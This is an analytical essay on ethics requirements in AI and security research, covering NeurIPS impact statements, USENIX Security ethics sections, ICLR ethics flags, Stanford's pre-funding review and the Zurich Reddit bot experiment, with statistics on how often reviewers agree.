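In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a broader impact statement, which was the first large trial of a written ethical duty in machine learning. It made the statement optional a year later. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) sorts the contents of a sample of these statements into themes. Authors differed in whether they described good or bad consequences, how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. Their subjects included bias, privacy, labour and the environment, and some authors recommended ways to reduce future harm.

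In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all of the about 1,900 papers at the conference. They measured how far authors engaged with the task and whether those authors were willing to discuss harms as well as benefits, and compared the results by region, subject and type of institution. They concluded that a venue needs to create the right incentives, set clear expectations, and encourage open and constructive discussion.

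These studies are good evidence of what researchers wrote under a mandatory rule with little guidance, but weaker evidence of how the rule affected research. They had no comparison group of authors who were free to write nothing, and a statement written for a finished paper does not show whether its authors would have designed the project differently. Most researchers in the survey that Srikumar and colleagues cited had spent less than two hours on their statement, which suggests that large changes were rare.

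The requirement may have had more influence on institutions. Luccioni and colleagues write that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford cited the NeurIPS ethics review process as an impetus for their own internal reviews. But Microsoft's research arm had reviewed projects since 2013, according to Bernstein and colleagues, so the NeurIPS process cannot fully explain Microsoft's reviews. The institutions also credited the review process as a whole, and the statement was only one part of it.

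Sri Ramulu and colleagues also cite evidence from a neighbouring profession, where McNamara and colleagues found that codes of ethics such as the ACM's had no significant effect on professionals' decisions. Unlike a mandatory section, a code doesn't require a response, so this finding applies more directly to publishing principles than to making authors write about them.

### The ethics section at USENIX Security

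USENIX Security went further than NeurIPS, because its chairs rejected papers that lacked the required section. Before 2025, authors at the four leading security conferences could mostly choose whether to discuss ethics. Hantke and colleagues searched the accepted papers from 2024 for ethics-related terms and found them in 28.3% of papers at USENIX Security and 22.3% across all four. A keyword search can miss authors who discussed harm in other words, but the new rule clearly affected many authors who had not been writing about ethics.

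Not everyone noticed the change. The main changes that USENIX (2024) listed in its call for papers for the first submission deadline, 4 September 2024, included new ethics guidelines and an extra page to discuss ethics and compliance with the open science policy, which concerns the sharing of data and code. Authors who read only this list could have thought the extra page was optional. In a later version of the list, USENIX described the discussion as mandatory.

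Hantke and colleagues attribute the first-cycle rejection rate of over 20% primarily to missing ethics sections. The rate comes from a message from the program chairs, which Doupé (2025) quotes in part in *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*. In the quoted part, the chairs report that they administratively rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions for not complying with the submission policies, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. They give no separate figure there for ethics sections, and authors could have broken other rules, such as the new open science policy. If "primarily" means more than half, at least 123 first-cycle papers were rejected for a missing ethics section.

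The two accounts are consistent if the first cycle had fewer than 1,225 submissions, since 245 would then be more than 20% of them. The second cycle would have had more than 1,160 submissions and an administrative rejection rate of at most about 9%.

Between the cycles, USENIX changed its instructions to require a separate section titled "Ethics considerations" immediately before the references. Authors had 13 pages for the main text and one extra page for ethics and open science together. The instructions were still confusing, because another passage allowed authors to discuss ethics in the main body, on the extra page or in both. The fall in rejections suggests that authors learned to follow the rules within months, but it is not evidence that they had thought about ethics.

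The interviews offer mixed evidence on that point. Two junior researchers said they had copied text from other papers or used language models to write the ethics section. Another interviewee recalled thinking "more about ethics" than for any other conference, and has since treated that work as the starting point for new papers. More than half of the 20 interviewees said ethics sections help them reflect on their research. Since people like to appear conscientious in an interview about ethics, they probably overreported reflection and underreported copying.

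Even some who valued the sections disliked how the conference enforced them. One program chair said of the mandatory rule that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because it led to rejections without review. Others answered that authors are responsible for reading the call for papers. Six interviewees thought that some work, such as cryptographic studies or the analysis of code on the researchers' own machines, does not need a detailed discussion of ethics. USENIX held that a conference focused on applications should expect ethics to play a role in every submission. Sri Ramulu and colleagues offer a reason for this view, which is that people can use cryptographic systems for bad purposes as well as good ones, and a tool that helps developers find flaws can also help attackers.

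For 2026, the organisers let authors depart from the suggested analysis, as USENIX Security had done in 2025, but now required them to justify the alternative. If different ethical principles led to different conclusions, authors had to explain which path they chose and why. The organisers also told them not to pick a decision first and then look for an argument to support it, and to accept that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do or publish the research.

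The requirements for form were much less flexible. The required section title changed from "Ethics considerations" to "Ethical Considerations", and the chairs could reject a paper for a wrong title, even if the team had only reused its heading from the year before.

Under USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), the ethics appendix is "no longer mandatory" for the 2027 symposium, though it is strongly encouraged. Reviewers will still evaluate the ethics of every paper, and the conference can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. But if authors do not discuss ethics adequately, the organisers may now ask them for more information. The organisers expect most papers to use established methods and need only limited analysis, and they want to reserve substantial effort for new or serious risks.

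Defenders of local judgement can cite this change as a retreat from a rule that had not worked. The call lists the change without explaining it, so the organisers may also have wanted to save reviewers' time. They still require every paper to have an appendix on open science, so they have not abandoned compulsory sections altogether.

### Why a statement may be empty

Mandatory statements can be empty for at least three reasons, each calling for a different remedy, though their critics often treat an empty one as proof that written requirements don't work.

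Requiring every author to write an ethics section may itself cause empty statements, because people whose work raises no serious ethical question still have to write something. If so, most empty statements should come from low-risk papers, and they should disappear once those authors can declare that the subject doesn't apply. The six interviewees who saw little need for a detailed discussion in some kinds of work support this explanation.

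The criteria may instead be so vague that even authors with a real ethical problem write in generalities because they don't know what reviewers want. If so, empty statements should also appear in high-risk papers, and specific questions or worked examples should improve them. The theorist whose work fitted no ethics category is one case of this. Several other interviewees asked for example papers, and Ashurst and colleagues called for clearer expectations after studying the NeurIPS statements.

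Penalties for form may also make ethics statements more alike. If a paper can be rejected for a missing heading, authors will concentrate on the heading, and copying text from an accepted paper will look like the safest choice. If this explanation is right, statements should become more alike after a conference starts rejecting papers over form, and more varied if it only asks authors to correct the mistake. The explanation fits the complaints about USENIX Security better than the experience of NeurIPS in 2020, where ordinary reviewers were to judge only the technical contribution.

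The existing evidence can't separate the effects of the duty to write about ethics, the new guidelines and the rejections, because USENIX Security introduced all three at almost the same time. The interviews suggest that a duty to write does not always lead to empty text, since one person thought harder than ever under the same rule that led others to copy.

Comparing USENIX Security with ACM CCS would help to isolate the effect of requiring an ethics appendix from every paper. In 2026 CCS shared USENIX Security's guidance but required the appendix only for papers with potential ethical concerns. If the universal requirement causes empty statements, they should be common in low-risk papers at USENIX Security and rare at CCS, while statements in high-risk papers should be of similar quality at both conferences. Independent readers would need to classify the papers by risk without seeing the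 ethics sections, because otherwise papers whose authors missed a risk would end up in the wrong group.

Vague criteria are the easiest cause to test by experiment. A conference could randomly assign authors either a general instruction to discuss ethics or a set of specific questions, with the same duty and penalties for both groups. Randomising penalties would be harder, because authors would reasonably object if chance decided whether a formatting mistake led to rejection. Organisers could instead give every author a few days to correct a missing or misnamed section, and compare the statements with those from the year before.

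The 2027 change at USENIX Security is a poor natural experiment for this purpose. The organisers still refer authors to the 2026 guidelines, so the criteria have hardly changed. They also relaxed the duty to write an appendix and the penalty at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The authors who still write an appendix will be those who care more, so the average statement may improve even if nobody thinks harder than before.

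Researchers would also need a better measure than the text of the ethics statement. A long and specific statement used to be a sign of effort, but authors can now generate one with a language model. For 2027, USENIX lets authors use AI tools to prepare submissions if they review the output as if they had written it themselves. Researchers could instead measure whether authors identified the harms that independent experts found in the same paper. Organisers could also ask authors just after submission when they first discussed ethics and what they changed as a result, then check some of the answers against records, such as the date a team reported a flaw.

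### Checklists as a remedy

Several of the security researchers suggested replacing free-form sections with a NeurIPS-style checklist that combines standard questions with open fields. Hantke and colleagues propose a variant in which authors use the four questions from the 2026 USENIX Security guidelines to decide whether they need to write an ethics section.

A checklist helps authors avoid penalties for errors of form. If the questions are part of the online submission system, authors cannot forget the section or give it the wrong title, because the system will not accept the paper until they have answered. This would probably have prevented most of the 2025 rejections for missing sections. A checklist also reduces the work for authors, who can finish it in minutes if their paper is low-risk.

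Whether requiring statements from authors helps with vague criteria depends on what they must state. Almost anyone can sincerely make the general attestation that USENIX Security required, even an author who has overlooked a serious problem. But the 2026 guidelines also instruct authors to state to whom they disclosed a vulnerability and what happened next. To answer, an author must have done something that a reviewer can check.

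The voice-cloning team could truthfully confirm that it had considered privacy. It would have to be more precise if the form asked whether the training data included identifiable people who had not agreed to its use, how many there were, and whether anyone could download their recordings. Authors can answer these questions without recognising an ethical problem, so the questions could work even for those who don't realise that ethics applies to their work, and the committee would still make the judgement.

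Checklists cannot anticipate every problem, though, and ticking boxes can become as mechanical as copying paragraphs. The security researchers preferred free text to ready-made categories for giving feedback to authors in review forms (average ratings of 4.35 and 3.15 out of 5), because many ethical concerns are specific to one paper. It would be sensible to ask a few factual questions about every paper and require a written analysis only when the answers reveal a risk. The 2027 policy at USENIX Security has a similar aim, but it has no common questions at submission, so authors must work out for themselves whether their paper is straightforward.

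## The case for reviewing research before it is carried out

Authors answer a conference's submission questions after doing the work, however well the questions are worded. The voice-cloning team could still delete recordings or restrict access to its model, but it could no longer ask for the speakers' consent before training on their voices. Some researchers therefore think the timing of ethics review matters more than its criteria, and that someone should examine a project while its plan can still change.

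Institutional boards already review research before it begins. The ethics committee of the University of Zurich's arts faculty, for example, does not register finished studies or data collection that has already begun, according to its guide for applicants, *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025).

### What happened to flagged papers after rejection

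If late review works, authors should change their research after a reviewer raises an ethical concern. In September 2026 Nishi and colleagues published a test of this that tracked flagged ICLR papers through later versions. They chose ICLR because it releases all submissions and reviews, whereas NeurIPS and ICML release rejected papers only if the authors agree.

The team collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026 and searched the reviews for a ticked ethics box. They found 2,498 flagged submissions, about 5% of the total. The 2021 data included no public flags. The yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, but ICLR also grew quickly, so the rise is poor evidence that papers were becoming more troubling.

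Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or coauthors before they resubmit it, so the team searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, using variants of each title, the authors' surnames and key terms from the abstract. They ranked 6,618 candidates by similarity, kept the 601 best matches, read each pair of papers and confirmed 446 resubmissions.

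For each pair, the researchers found the concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions, and assigned one of five codes. "Procedures" covers matters such as consent, oversight and access to data, while "methods" covers data, models, evaluations and experimental design.

| Change after the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change related to the concern | 217 | 48.7% |
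| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

If the voice-cloning team responded to a flag by adding a paragraph about fraud, its paper would fall into the second row. The team would have to restrict downloads or remove the patients' recordings for the paper to fall into one of the last three rows, which together contain 76 papers (17%). The changes in those papers included new safety evaluations, the removal of identifying details and tighter access to data.

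The 17% may understate the effect of flags. The study leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, as Nishi and colleagues acknowledge. Its search probably missed some of the projects that changed most, since it looked for similar titles and abstracts. The study also leaves out accepted papers, although ICLR made some acceptances in 2023 conditional on changes.

The figure may also overstate the effect. Authors revise methods for many reasons, and the researchers had no comparison group of unflagged papers. When they read 25 complete review histories, they classed six as cases of pre-existing practice. For example, a resubmission that mentions board approval for the first time may report an approval obtained before the original submission.

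Another problem is that the team coded whether authors acted on a concern, not whether the concern was justified. In 2022, most of the flags that NeurIPS reviewers raised without choosing a category turned out to be groundless. If many ICLR flags were too, authors were often right to leave their research unchanged. The four coders met regularly to align their judgements but did not report how often they agreed.

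### Whether lateness is the reason

The low rate of change may mean that review comes too late, but authors may also ignore a concern because reviewers lose their influence once the paper is rejected, or because they do not respect the criticism. In the 25 histories, authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version. This suggests lost influence more than lateness, since the authors had offered the changes themselves.

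Three of the 25 invited authors agreed to an interview. One said peer review was "mostly to filter out papers". Another compared it to a coin flip and had rewritten the abstract and introduction but left the methods and results almost untouched. The third had accepted several concerns as fair but thought the main criticism was about presentation. This author's team still cut part of the work and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation. Three people cannot represent the field, but the third case shows that a team can redo expensive work late in a project if it thinks this will help the paper.

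If lateness were the main obstacle, we would expect authors to mostly make changes that are still easy at the end. Authors changed procedures in 71 papers and methods in 62, but these counts do not show whether the changes were easy, because each category includes both easy and hard ones. Procedural changes, for example, include restricting access to a dataset, which a team can do in an afternoon, and obtaining consent from thousands of people, which may be impossible.

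Nishi and colleagues propose a remedy for each explanation. Authors would disclose earlier ethics flags in confidence, which would keep some pressure on a team after rejection. Matching reviewers more closely to the subject would make their criticism harder to dismiss. So that review comes sooner, they suggest that conferences require an early-stage ethics submission before authors may submit the full paper. Reviewers would assess the planned data collection and experimental design, and leave broader criticism for the later review.

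### Stanford's condition on funding

Stanford University has tried a different way to enforce early review. A large AI institute at the university releases grant money to a project only after the project completes the Ethics and Society Review, which Bernstein and colleagues designed.

Applicants attach a statement of at least a page to their proposal, describing the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles that researchers in their field should follow and explain how their own design applies them. The organisers added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

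The institute first judges scientific merit and forwards only the proposals it wants to fund, which keeps the ethics panel's workload small. At least two faculty members read each proposal, one from the general field and one with a complementary background. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases. Some applicants can go ahead at once, while others must first answer the panel's questions, sometimes over several rounds. The panel can recommend against funding as a last resort, but the institute makes the final decision.

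In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and in the end it supported every proposal.

Applicants for the small projects most often wrote about whether their data or participants represented the right people (18 of 35). Panel members most often raised harms to particular groups (11), followed by malicious uses and the lack of diverse perspectives in the design (8 each). In 26 of the 35 projects, the panel identified at least one issue that the applicants had not mentioned.

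The team behind one of the large projects wanted to build AI tutors that would keep students engaged over the long term. Panel members pointed out that such a system might learn to focus on the students who were easiest to retain and neglect those most likely to drop out. They also asked whether schools would use it to replace teachers. The team committed to designing the tutor for classrooms with a teacher present, testing it with diverse groups and consulting experts on educational equity. A conference reviewer could have raised the same points, but only after the tutor had been built.

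The panel achieved less in another case. A team developing a sensor for stress at work had written only that it would take privacy seriously. After a meeting and further correspondence, the team promised to explain the importance of its privacy protections in every resulting paper. This might influence other researchers, but the promise covers only what the team will write.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey afterwards, and 58% of them said the review had influenced the design of their project. Among those the panel had asked for a response, the figure was 67%. Everyone who answered the survey was willing to go through the review again, although 37% of those who had not needed to respond to the panel would do so only if the institute required it.

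In interviews with 16 researchers, four could name a specific change resulting from the review, and one of these had reorganised the project's main research question around privacy. Six were at too early a stage to identify any change but expected the review to shape their work. Five saw no effect. The remaining researcher said that the review could have made a difference, but the panel's concerns were about data collection that was already complete, even though the review took place before funding.

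The scheme's designers ran this evaluation, though they brought in outside researchers for the interviews. They had no record of what applicants thought about ethics beforehand, and a few people said they had applied partly because of the review. The first-year results also came too soon to show whether teams kept their promises. The organisers planned to check this through grant holders' annual reports to the institute.

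### Why 58% and 17% measure different things

Stanford's 58% counts people who felt that a review had influenced them, while ICLR's 17% counts papers in which an outsider could see a relevant change. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that early review works more than three times as well. The stress-sensing team could honestly report that review had influenced its project. If it had made the same promise after an ICLR flag and kept it, the coders would probably have recorded a change of wording.

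The two studies also covered different groups. The Stanford survey covered projects that had won a grant, whether or not the panel had concerns about them, and respondents had reason to speak well of a scheme tied to their funding. The ICLR study covered only papers that a reviewer had flagged and that were not accepted.

Each method also misses changes that the other could find. Comparing versions of a paper would not show that a researcher dropped a risky dataset while planning the project. A survey would capture that decision if the researcher remembered it, but would also capture intended changes that were never made. The closest Stanford equivalent to the ICLR figure is the four of 16 interviewees (25%) who named a specific change, though this is still self-reported and comes from a very small group.

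A fair comparison would use the same measure for both kinds of review. A funder could save each proposal as first submitted. Coders who did not know which projects had received an early review could later compare the proposals with the published papers. If the funder chose at random which projects to review early, differences between the groups could be attributed to the early review.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

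An early review can identify the right problems without changing anything. According to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), researchers ran an AI experiment on the discussion site Reddit between November 2024 and March 2025. Without telling anyone, they had AI bots take part in r/changemyview, a forum where members debate one another's opinions.

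404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that some bots claimed to be rape survivors and others claimed to be Black opponents of the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers also had a separate AI system infer users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts so the bots could argue more effectively. They falsely told this system that the users had given informed consent. Neither the forum's moderators nor Reddit knew about the experiment until it was over.

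An ethics committee at the University of Zurich had known about the study since April 2024. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, a university researcher had presented it as one of four studies, and the only one that involved AI bots. The university told 404 Media that the committee had considered the study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

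About seven months before the experiment began, the committee had objected to the two features that later caused most of the outrage. Retraction Watch reported that the researchers had not followed the committee's recommendations and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The forum's rules banned AI bots, and the team at first argued that the subject was important enough to study "even if it meant disobeying the rules", but later apologised.

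The University of Zurich told 404 Media that the committee's assessments are "recommendations that are not legally binding" and that researchers are themselves responsible for carrying out and publishing their projects. This is consistent with the committee's rules, the *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), in force since February 2021. Under these rules, the committee examines a project when the project leader applies, then gives a positive, negative or conditionally positive opinion. The rules provide no means of enforcing a condition. The university did not specify in its statement which kind of opinion the committee gave in this case.

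Responsibility for the experiment is also disputed. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards, and that none of its researchers or students were working on the project while it ran. If so, the committee had reviewed the plan but had no authority over the person who carried it out. A funder that paid in stages could have kept some control over the project after the researcher left.

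The researchers decided not to publish their results, and the university said that the committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments. The decision not to publish came too late to protect the people on the forum, as rejection by a conference would have.

Supporters of early review can reply that the case discredits advice without authority, not early review itself. Stanford's panel also gives advice, but applicants cannot get their funding until the review process ends. Under University of Zurich policy, a funder or publisher can create similar pressure by requesting an ethical review, which may then become necessary for a project that would not otherwise need one.

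### Linking review boards in security research

Hantke and colleagues describe the same recurring concern in the security research literature, that ethical evaluation often comes only after the research. One proposed remedy is preregistration, which is already established in medicine and the social sciences. Researchers file their plan before they collect any data, so that reviewers can comment on it and later compare it with what the team did.

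Preregistration needs someone competent to read the plans. A university's review board may have nobody who understands the risks of, for example, scanning thousands of other people's servers. Alexandra Dirksen, a security researcher at the Technical University of Braunschweig, and several coauthors have proposed Federated Ethics Boards, a framework for connecting the ethics committees of different institutions. In a press release from TU Braunschweig (2025), Dirksen argues that committees now vary so much that their procedures are often insufficient and "sometimes even arbitrary".

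Through a network, a board could consult specialists at another institution instead of guessing or declaring a study outside its remit, as the board in the Linux kernel case did. Boards could also compare their decisions on similar plans. Research ethics staff at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, are looking for other boards to build a larger network. They are searching within the Helmholtz Association, the research organisation to which CISPA belongs.

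A federation would not by itself give its members power over researchers. If the Zurich committee had belonged to one, it might have received better advice about online communities, but its advice to researchers would still not have been binding.

### What early reviewers would need to know

Defenders of a common standard reply that reviewers need criteria for plans just as much as for papers. The Stanford experience supports them. Panel members disagreed about how aggressively to criticise proposals or recommend rejection, and about when poor methods count as an ethical problem. Applicants complained most consistently that they had too little guidance. One engineer wanted specific questions, such as whether a system discriminates on a protected characteristic. A medical researcher said the process had not helped with the hard part, deciding whether the benefits outweighed the ethical concerns.

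In Zurich, published criteria would have helped with some of the committee's advice but not all of it. The committee already had written criteria. Under its rules, a project counts as ethically sound only if it follows the American Psychological Association's code, the Swiss Psychological Society's guidelines and any relevant guidelines of the discipline. The committee's advice to comply fully with the platform's rules was also clear, and the researchers knowingly broke those rules.

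The advice to inform participants "as much as possible" was much vaguer. A team could tell participants nothing and claim to have followed it, on the grounds that telling them anything in advance would ruin the experiment. Swissinfo cites two Irish researchers, Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who describe a middle course. Researchers can tell people that they are taking part in a study and ask for consent, but disguise its exact purpose, for example by calling a study of fake news a study of news in general. A criterion could require this unless the team showed why it would not work. The committee's 2025 guidance is clearer about what must happen after covert data collection: participants must agree in writing before researchers may use their data.

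The committee has since made its questions more specific. The University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), which researchers fill in before collecting data, includes a question about whether a study might conflict with the norms of a platform or community whose members take part. A very similar checklist with the same title from the Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät (2022), apparently an earlier edition, has no such question. The university does not explain the addition.

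The new question allows researchers to depart from local rules if they carefully weigh and justify doing so, but the checklist does not specify what justification would be good enough. The Reddit team, for example, offered the importance of its subject as a justification. The duty to seek review is also weaker. In 2022, researchers who answered yes to any of the main questions had to apply to the committee, but the 2026 version only recommends applying.

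In 2023 Reidsma, van der Ham and Continella turned existing guidance on the ethics of cybersecurity research into self-assessment questions that a review board can apply to proposed studies. They also included a procedure for disclosing security flaws and an outline of a university policy. A federation could adopt a similar set of questions so that its boards at least ask the same ones. Otherwise, researchers would have a reason to send their plans to the most lenient board.

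Conferences would need many more reviewers if they reviewed research plans in advance. If NeurIPS had required a plan for each of its 21,575 submissions in 2025 and given every plan two readers, as Stanford does, it would have needed 43,150 reviews, or 8,630 reviewers with five plans each. Plans that never became papers would add to the total. Stanford limited the number of reviews by considering only projects that the institute had already chosen to fund. A conference could similarly ask for plans only when a project met a published condition, such as collecting data from people without their knowledge.

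Early reviewers also know less about the result. When the voice-cloning team writes its plan, nobody can tell whether the model will need ten seconds of audio or ten minutes, which greatly affects how useful it would be for fraud. Someone would have to review the model again before release. If the team had followed an approved plan for collecting its recordings, it would also need to know whether a conference would accept that approval when the paper was submitted.

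## Whether reviewers disagree because standards are missing

An early approval is of little use to a research team if the conference's reviewers later see the project differently, and reviewers often disagree even among themselves. Supporters of a common standard think this happens because nobody has told reviewers what counts as a problem. Reviewers may also disagree because they overlook things, know different things or hold different values, and a standard would do less to address those causes.

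### The NeurIPS experiment with duplicate committees

The main measurement comes from NeurIPS 2021, where the program chairs wanted to know how much acceptance depends on luck. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, duplicated a random 10% of submissions. They recruited twice the usual number of reviewers for these papers and randomly split each paper's reviewers between the original and the copy. The two committees had different area chairs and senior area chairs, and neither knew that the other existed. When the initial reviews came out, 882 duplicated papers were still under review.

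One set of committees flagged 23 of these papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both.

| | Copy flagged | Copy not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original flagged | 3 | 20 |
| Original not flagged | 19 | 840 |

If the committees had flagged papers at random, they would have both flagged about 0.6 papers on average (23 × 22 ÷ 882). Random flagging would produce an overlap of three or more less than 2% of the time, so the committees were probably reacting to something in the papers. Their agreement was still weak, because when one committee flagged a paper, the other did so only about 13% of the time.

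Raw agreement was high largely because flags were rare. The committees made the same choice on 843 of 882 papers, or 95.6%, but committees flagging at random at the same rates would have agreed on 95.0%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement above chance divided by the most that anyone could achieve above chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

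A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means full agreement. For the flags, kappa is (0.9558 − 0.9503) ÷ (1 − 0.9503), or about 0.11. The committees had 39 disagreements, and chance would have produced about 44. NeurIPS did not publish kappa values, so those given here for the conference were calculated from its published counts and percentages.

The figure is imprecise because it depends on three papers. Kappa would have been 0.02 with one paper in common and 0.25 with six.

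Kappa can be lower when real problems are rare, even if committees are just as accurate. Suppose every committee catches 80% of the papers with a real problem and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If 30% of papers have a real problem, kappa between two committees will be about 0.67. If only 2% do, it will be about 0.35, because wrong flags then make up more than half of all flags. This happens in literature reviews too. In *Mobile health interventions for African adults with hypertension*, kappa was lower when the team screened titles and abstracts, probably in part because so few of the studies qualified.

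A low kappa for a rare event therefore doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of the same 882 papers, for a kappa of about 0.34. That is much higher than the 0.11 for ethics flags, but the committees accepted more than a fifth of the papers. The papers chosen as talks or "spotlights" are a fairer comparison, because they were about as rare as ethics flags. One set of committees chose 29 and the other 25, again with three in common, for a kappa of about 0.08.

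NeurIPS committees were thus about as inconsistent in identifying the best papers as the ethically doubtful ones. This weakens the argument that a missing ethics standard is to blame, since ordinary noise produces similar inconsistency elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because the chairs chose highlights partly for their broad appeal, which is a vague criterion too.

The wording of the review form may also have caused some of the disagreement. Reviewers had to say, yes or no, whether the paper should go to ethics review. The form linked to the conference's ethics guidelines but gave no threshold for referral. Two committees could have noticed the same privacy problem and agreed on how serious it was, yet answered differently because only one wanted a specialist's help.

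No later conference appears to have published a similar test of ethics flags. The only direct measurement is therefore five years old and predates both the NeurIPS code of ethics and the current review form. The closest later evidence on flags is from Nishi and colleagues, who read 25 ICLR review histories. In most of them, only one reviewer raised the ethical concern. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) provides a recent baseline for ordinary reviewing, based on 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer preferred one paper to another, a second, independent reviewer had the same preference 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

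### False flags and missed papers

The organisers' account of 2021 describes both false positives and false negatives. Bengio and colleagues report that more than one reviewer flagged the same paper in only eight cases across all submissions. They count a flag as a false positive if it was for poor presentation or plagiarism, or if it otherwise gave the ethics reviewers no cause for concern.

NeurIPS also accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions, and authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers, compared with 20% overall. But the lower acceptance rate doesn't show that reviewers used flags to punish weak papers, since carelessness could produce both bad science and bad ethics. In at least one of the ICLR histories, the reviewer who pressed the ethical concern scored the paper higher than the reviewers who hadn't flagged it did.

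False negatives are harder to count because no reviewer flagged them. Late in the process, the NeurIPS organisers searched the submissions for the names of datasets whose creators had withdrawn them for ethical reasons, and for work on surveillance or on generating faces and voices. They found papers that reviewers should have flagged but had not. The guidelines addressed such matters, so at least some of these reviewers had overlooked a problem or failed to recognise it.

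### Two ethics reviewers on the same paper

NeurIPS tried to assign two ethics reviewers to each flagged paper, and 202 papers received both reviews. For 61% of these, at least one reviewer ticked a box saying the paper had no ethical issue. In 42% of those cases, the other reviewer disagreed.

The reviewers split on about 26% of the papers (0.61 × 0.42). Both saw no issue in about 35%, and neither ticked the box in the remaining 39%, so they agreed on about 74%. Reviewers ticked the box about 48% of the time on average, so chance agreement would be about 50%, and kappa is about 0.49.

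The reviewers agreed less on whether authors had acknowledged the issue. In 82% of papers, at least one reviewer said the authors had not, and in 43% of those papers the other reviewer thought the acknowledgement adequate. That implies agreement on about 65% of papers and a kappa of about 0.23.

| Judgement at NeurIPS 2021 | Papers | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committees: flag for ethics review | 882 | 96% | 0.11 |
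| Committees: accept | 882 | 77% | 0.34 |
| Committees: highlight as a talk or spotlight | 882 | 95% | 0.08 |
| Ethics reviewers: no ethical issue | 202 | 74% | 0.49 |
| Ethics reviewers: issue not acknowledged | 202 | 65% | 0.23 |

The value of 0.23 is doubtful because some reviewers ticked two boxes that seem to contradict each other. Both reviewers saw no issue in 35% of papers, yet at least one reviewer reported an unacknowledged issue in 82%. These figures add up to 117%, so in at least 17% of papers a reviewer must have ticked both boxes, perhaps reasoning that authors cannot acknowledge an issue that does not exist. A better form would have asked about acknowledgement only after a reviewer had identified an issue.

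Another likely cause is incomplete reading. NeurIPS did not require ethics reviewers to read the whole paper, but reviewers found it hard to judge the authors' reflection without doing so. If one reviewer found a discussion of misuse in the appendix and the other never opened it, they would disagree about what the paper contains, and no ethical criterion would resolve that.

Ethics reviewers agreed on issues far more than committees agreed on which papers to flag, but the two kappas are not directly comparable. The ethics reviewers judged only papers that someone had already singled out, and a typical reviewer found an issue in about half of them. They also joined each paper's committee and its discussions, so their judgements may not have been fully independent. Still, the difference suggests that much of the difficulty is in noticing which papers may raise ethical issues.

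### What the ethics reviews disagreed about

For *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, David Liu, Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers. They sorted the issues into two broad kinds. Policy matters, such as missing documentation of IRB approval or no discussion of harms, came up in 21 reviews (22%). Issues that required more deliberation, such as surveillance, discrimination or a dubious dataset, came up in 67 reviews (70%).

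A reviewer can settle most policy matters by checking whether the paper contains something. The other issues leave far more room for disagreement, as the reviews show. In 14 of them, the ethics reviewer remarked that a problem affected a whole subfield. One reviewer of an image generation paper concluded that the danger of misuse was not unique to the method and should not prevent acceptance. Another excused a paper's use of questionable datasets because they were well established. But when other authors defended a model that needed a lot of data by saying that rival models needed just as much, their ethics reviewer replied that this did not address the core of the concern.

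These reviewers judged different papers, so they did not strictly contradict each other, but they gave different weight to the same excuse, that everyone else does it. NeurIPS could have told them how much weight to give it, as ACL Rolling Review does by setting its threshold at the current norms of the field.

Reviewers also differed in how much they asked of authors. In 51% of reviews, they recommended that the authors identify or discuss a problem, while 27% recommended steps to reduce the harm. Reviewers asked for additions in 64 cases and for removals in only six. Some of this variation is appropriate, because more serious problems need stronger remedies, but two reviewers who agree about a problem can differ over whether a paragraph discussing it is enough.

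Liu and colleagues found that 90% of the ethics reviews were consistent with the original flag. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because they counted a review as consistent if it mentioned any one of the flagged issues, or if the flag came without a reason. A review that discussed a flagged privacy concern only to dismiss it would also have counted. The sample includes every accepted paper with an ethics review but leaves out 215 rejected papers whose reviews NeurIPS did not publish, and the sharpest disagreements may be among those.

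### Committees that already have written criteria

If missing standards were the main cause of disagreement, committees that share written criteria should agree much more often. Medical research ethics committees are a test case because they have worked under common rules for decades.

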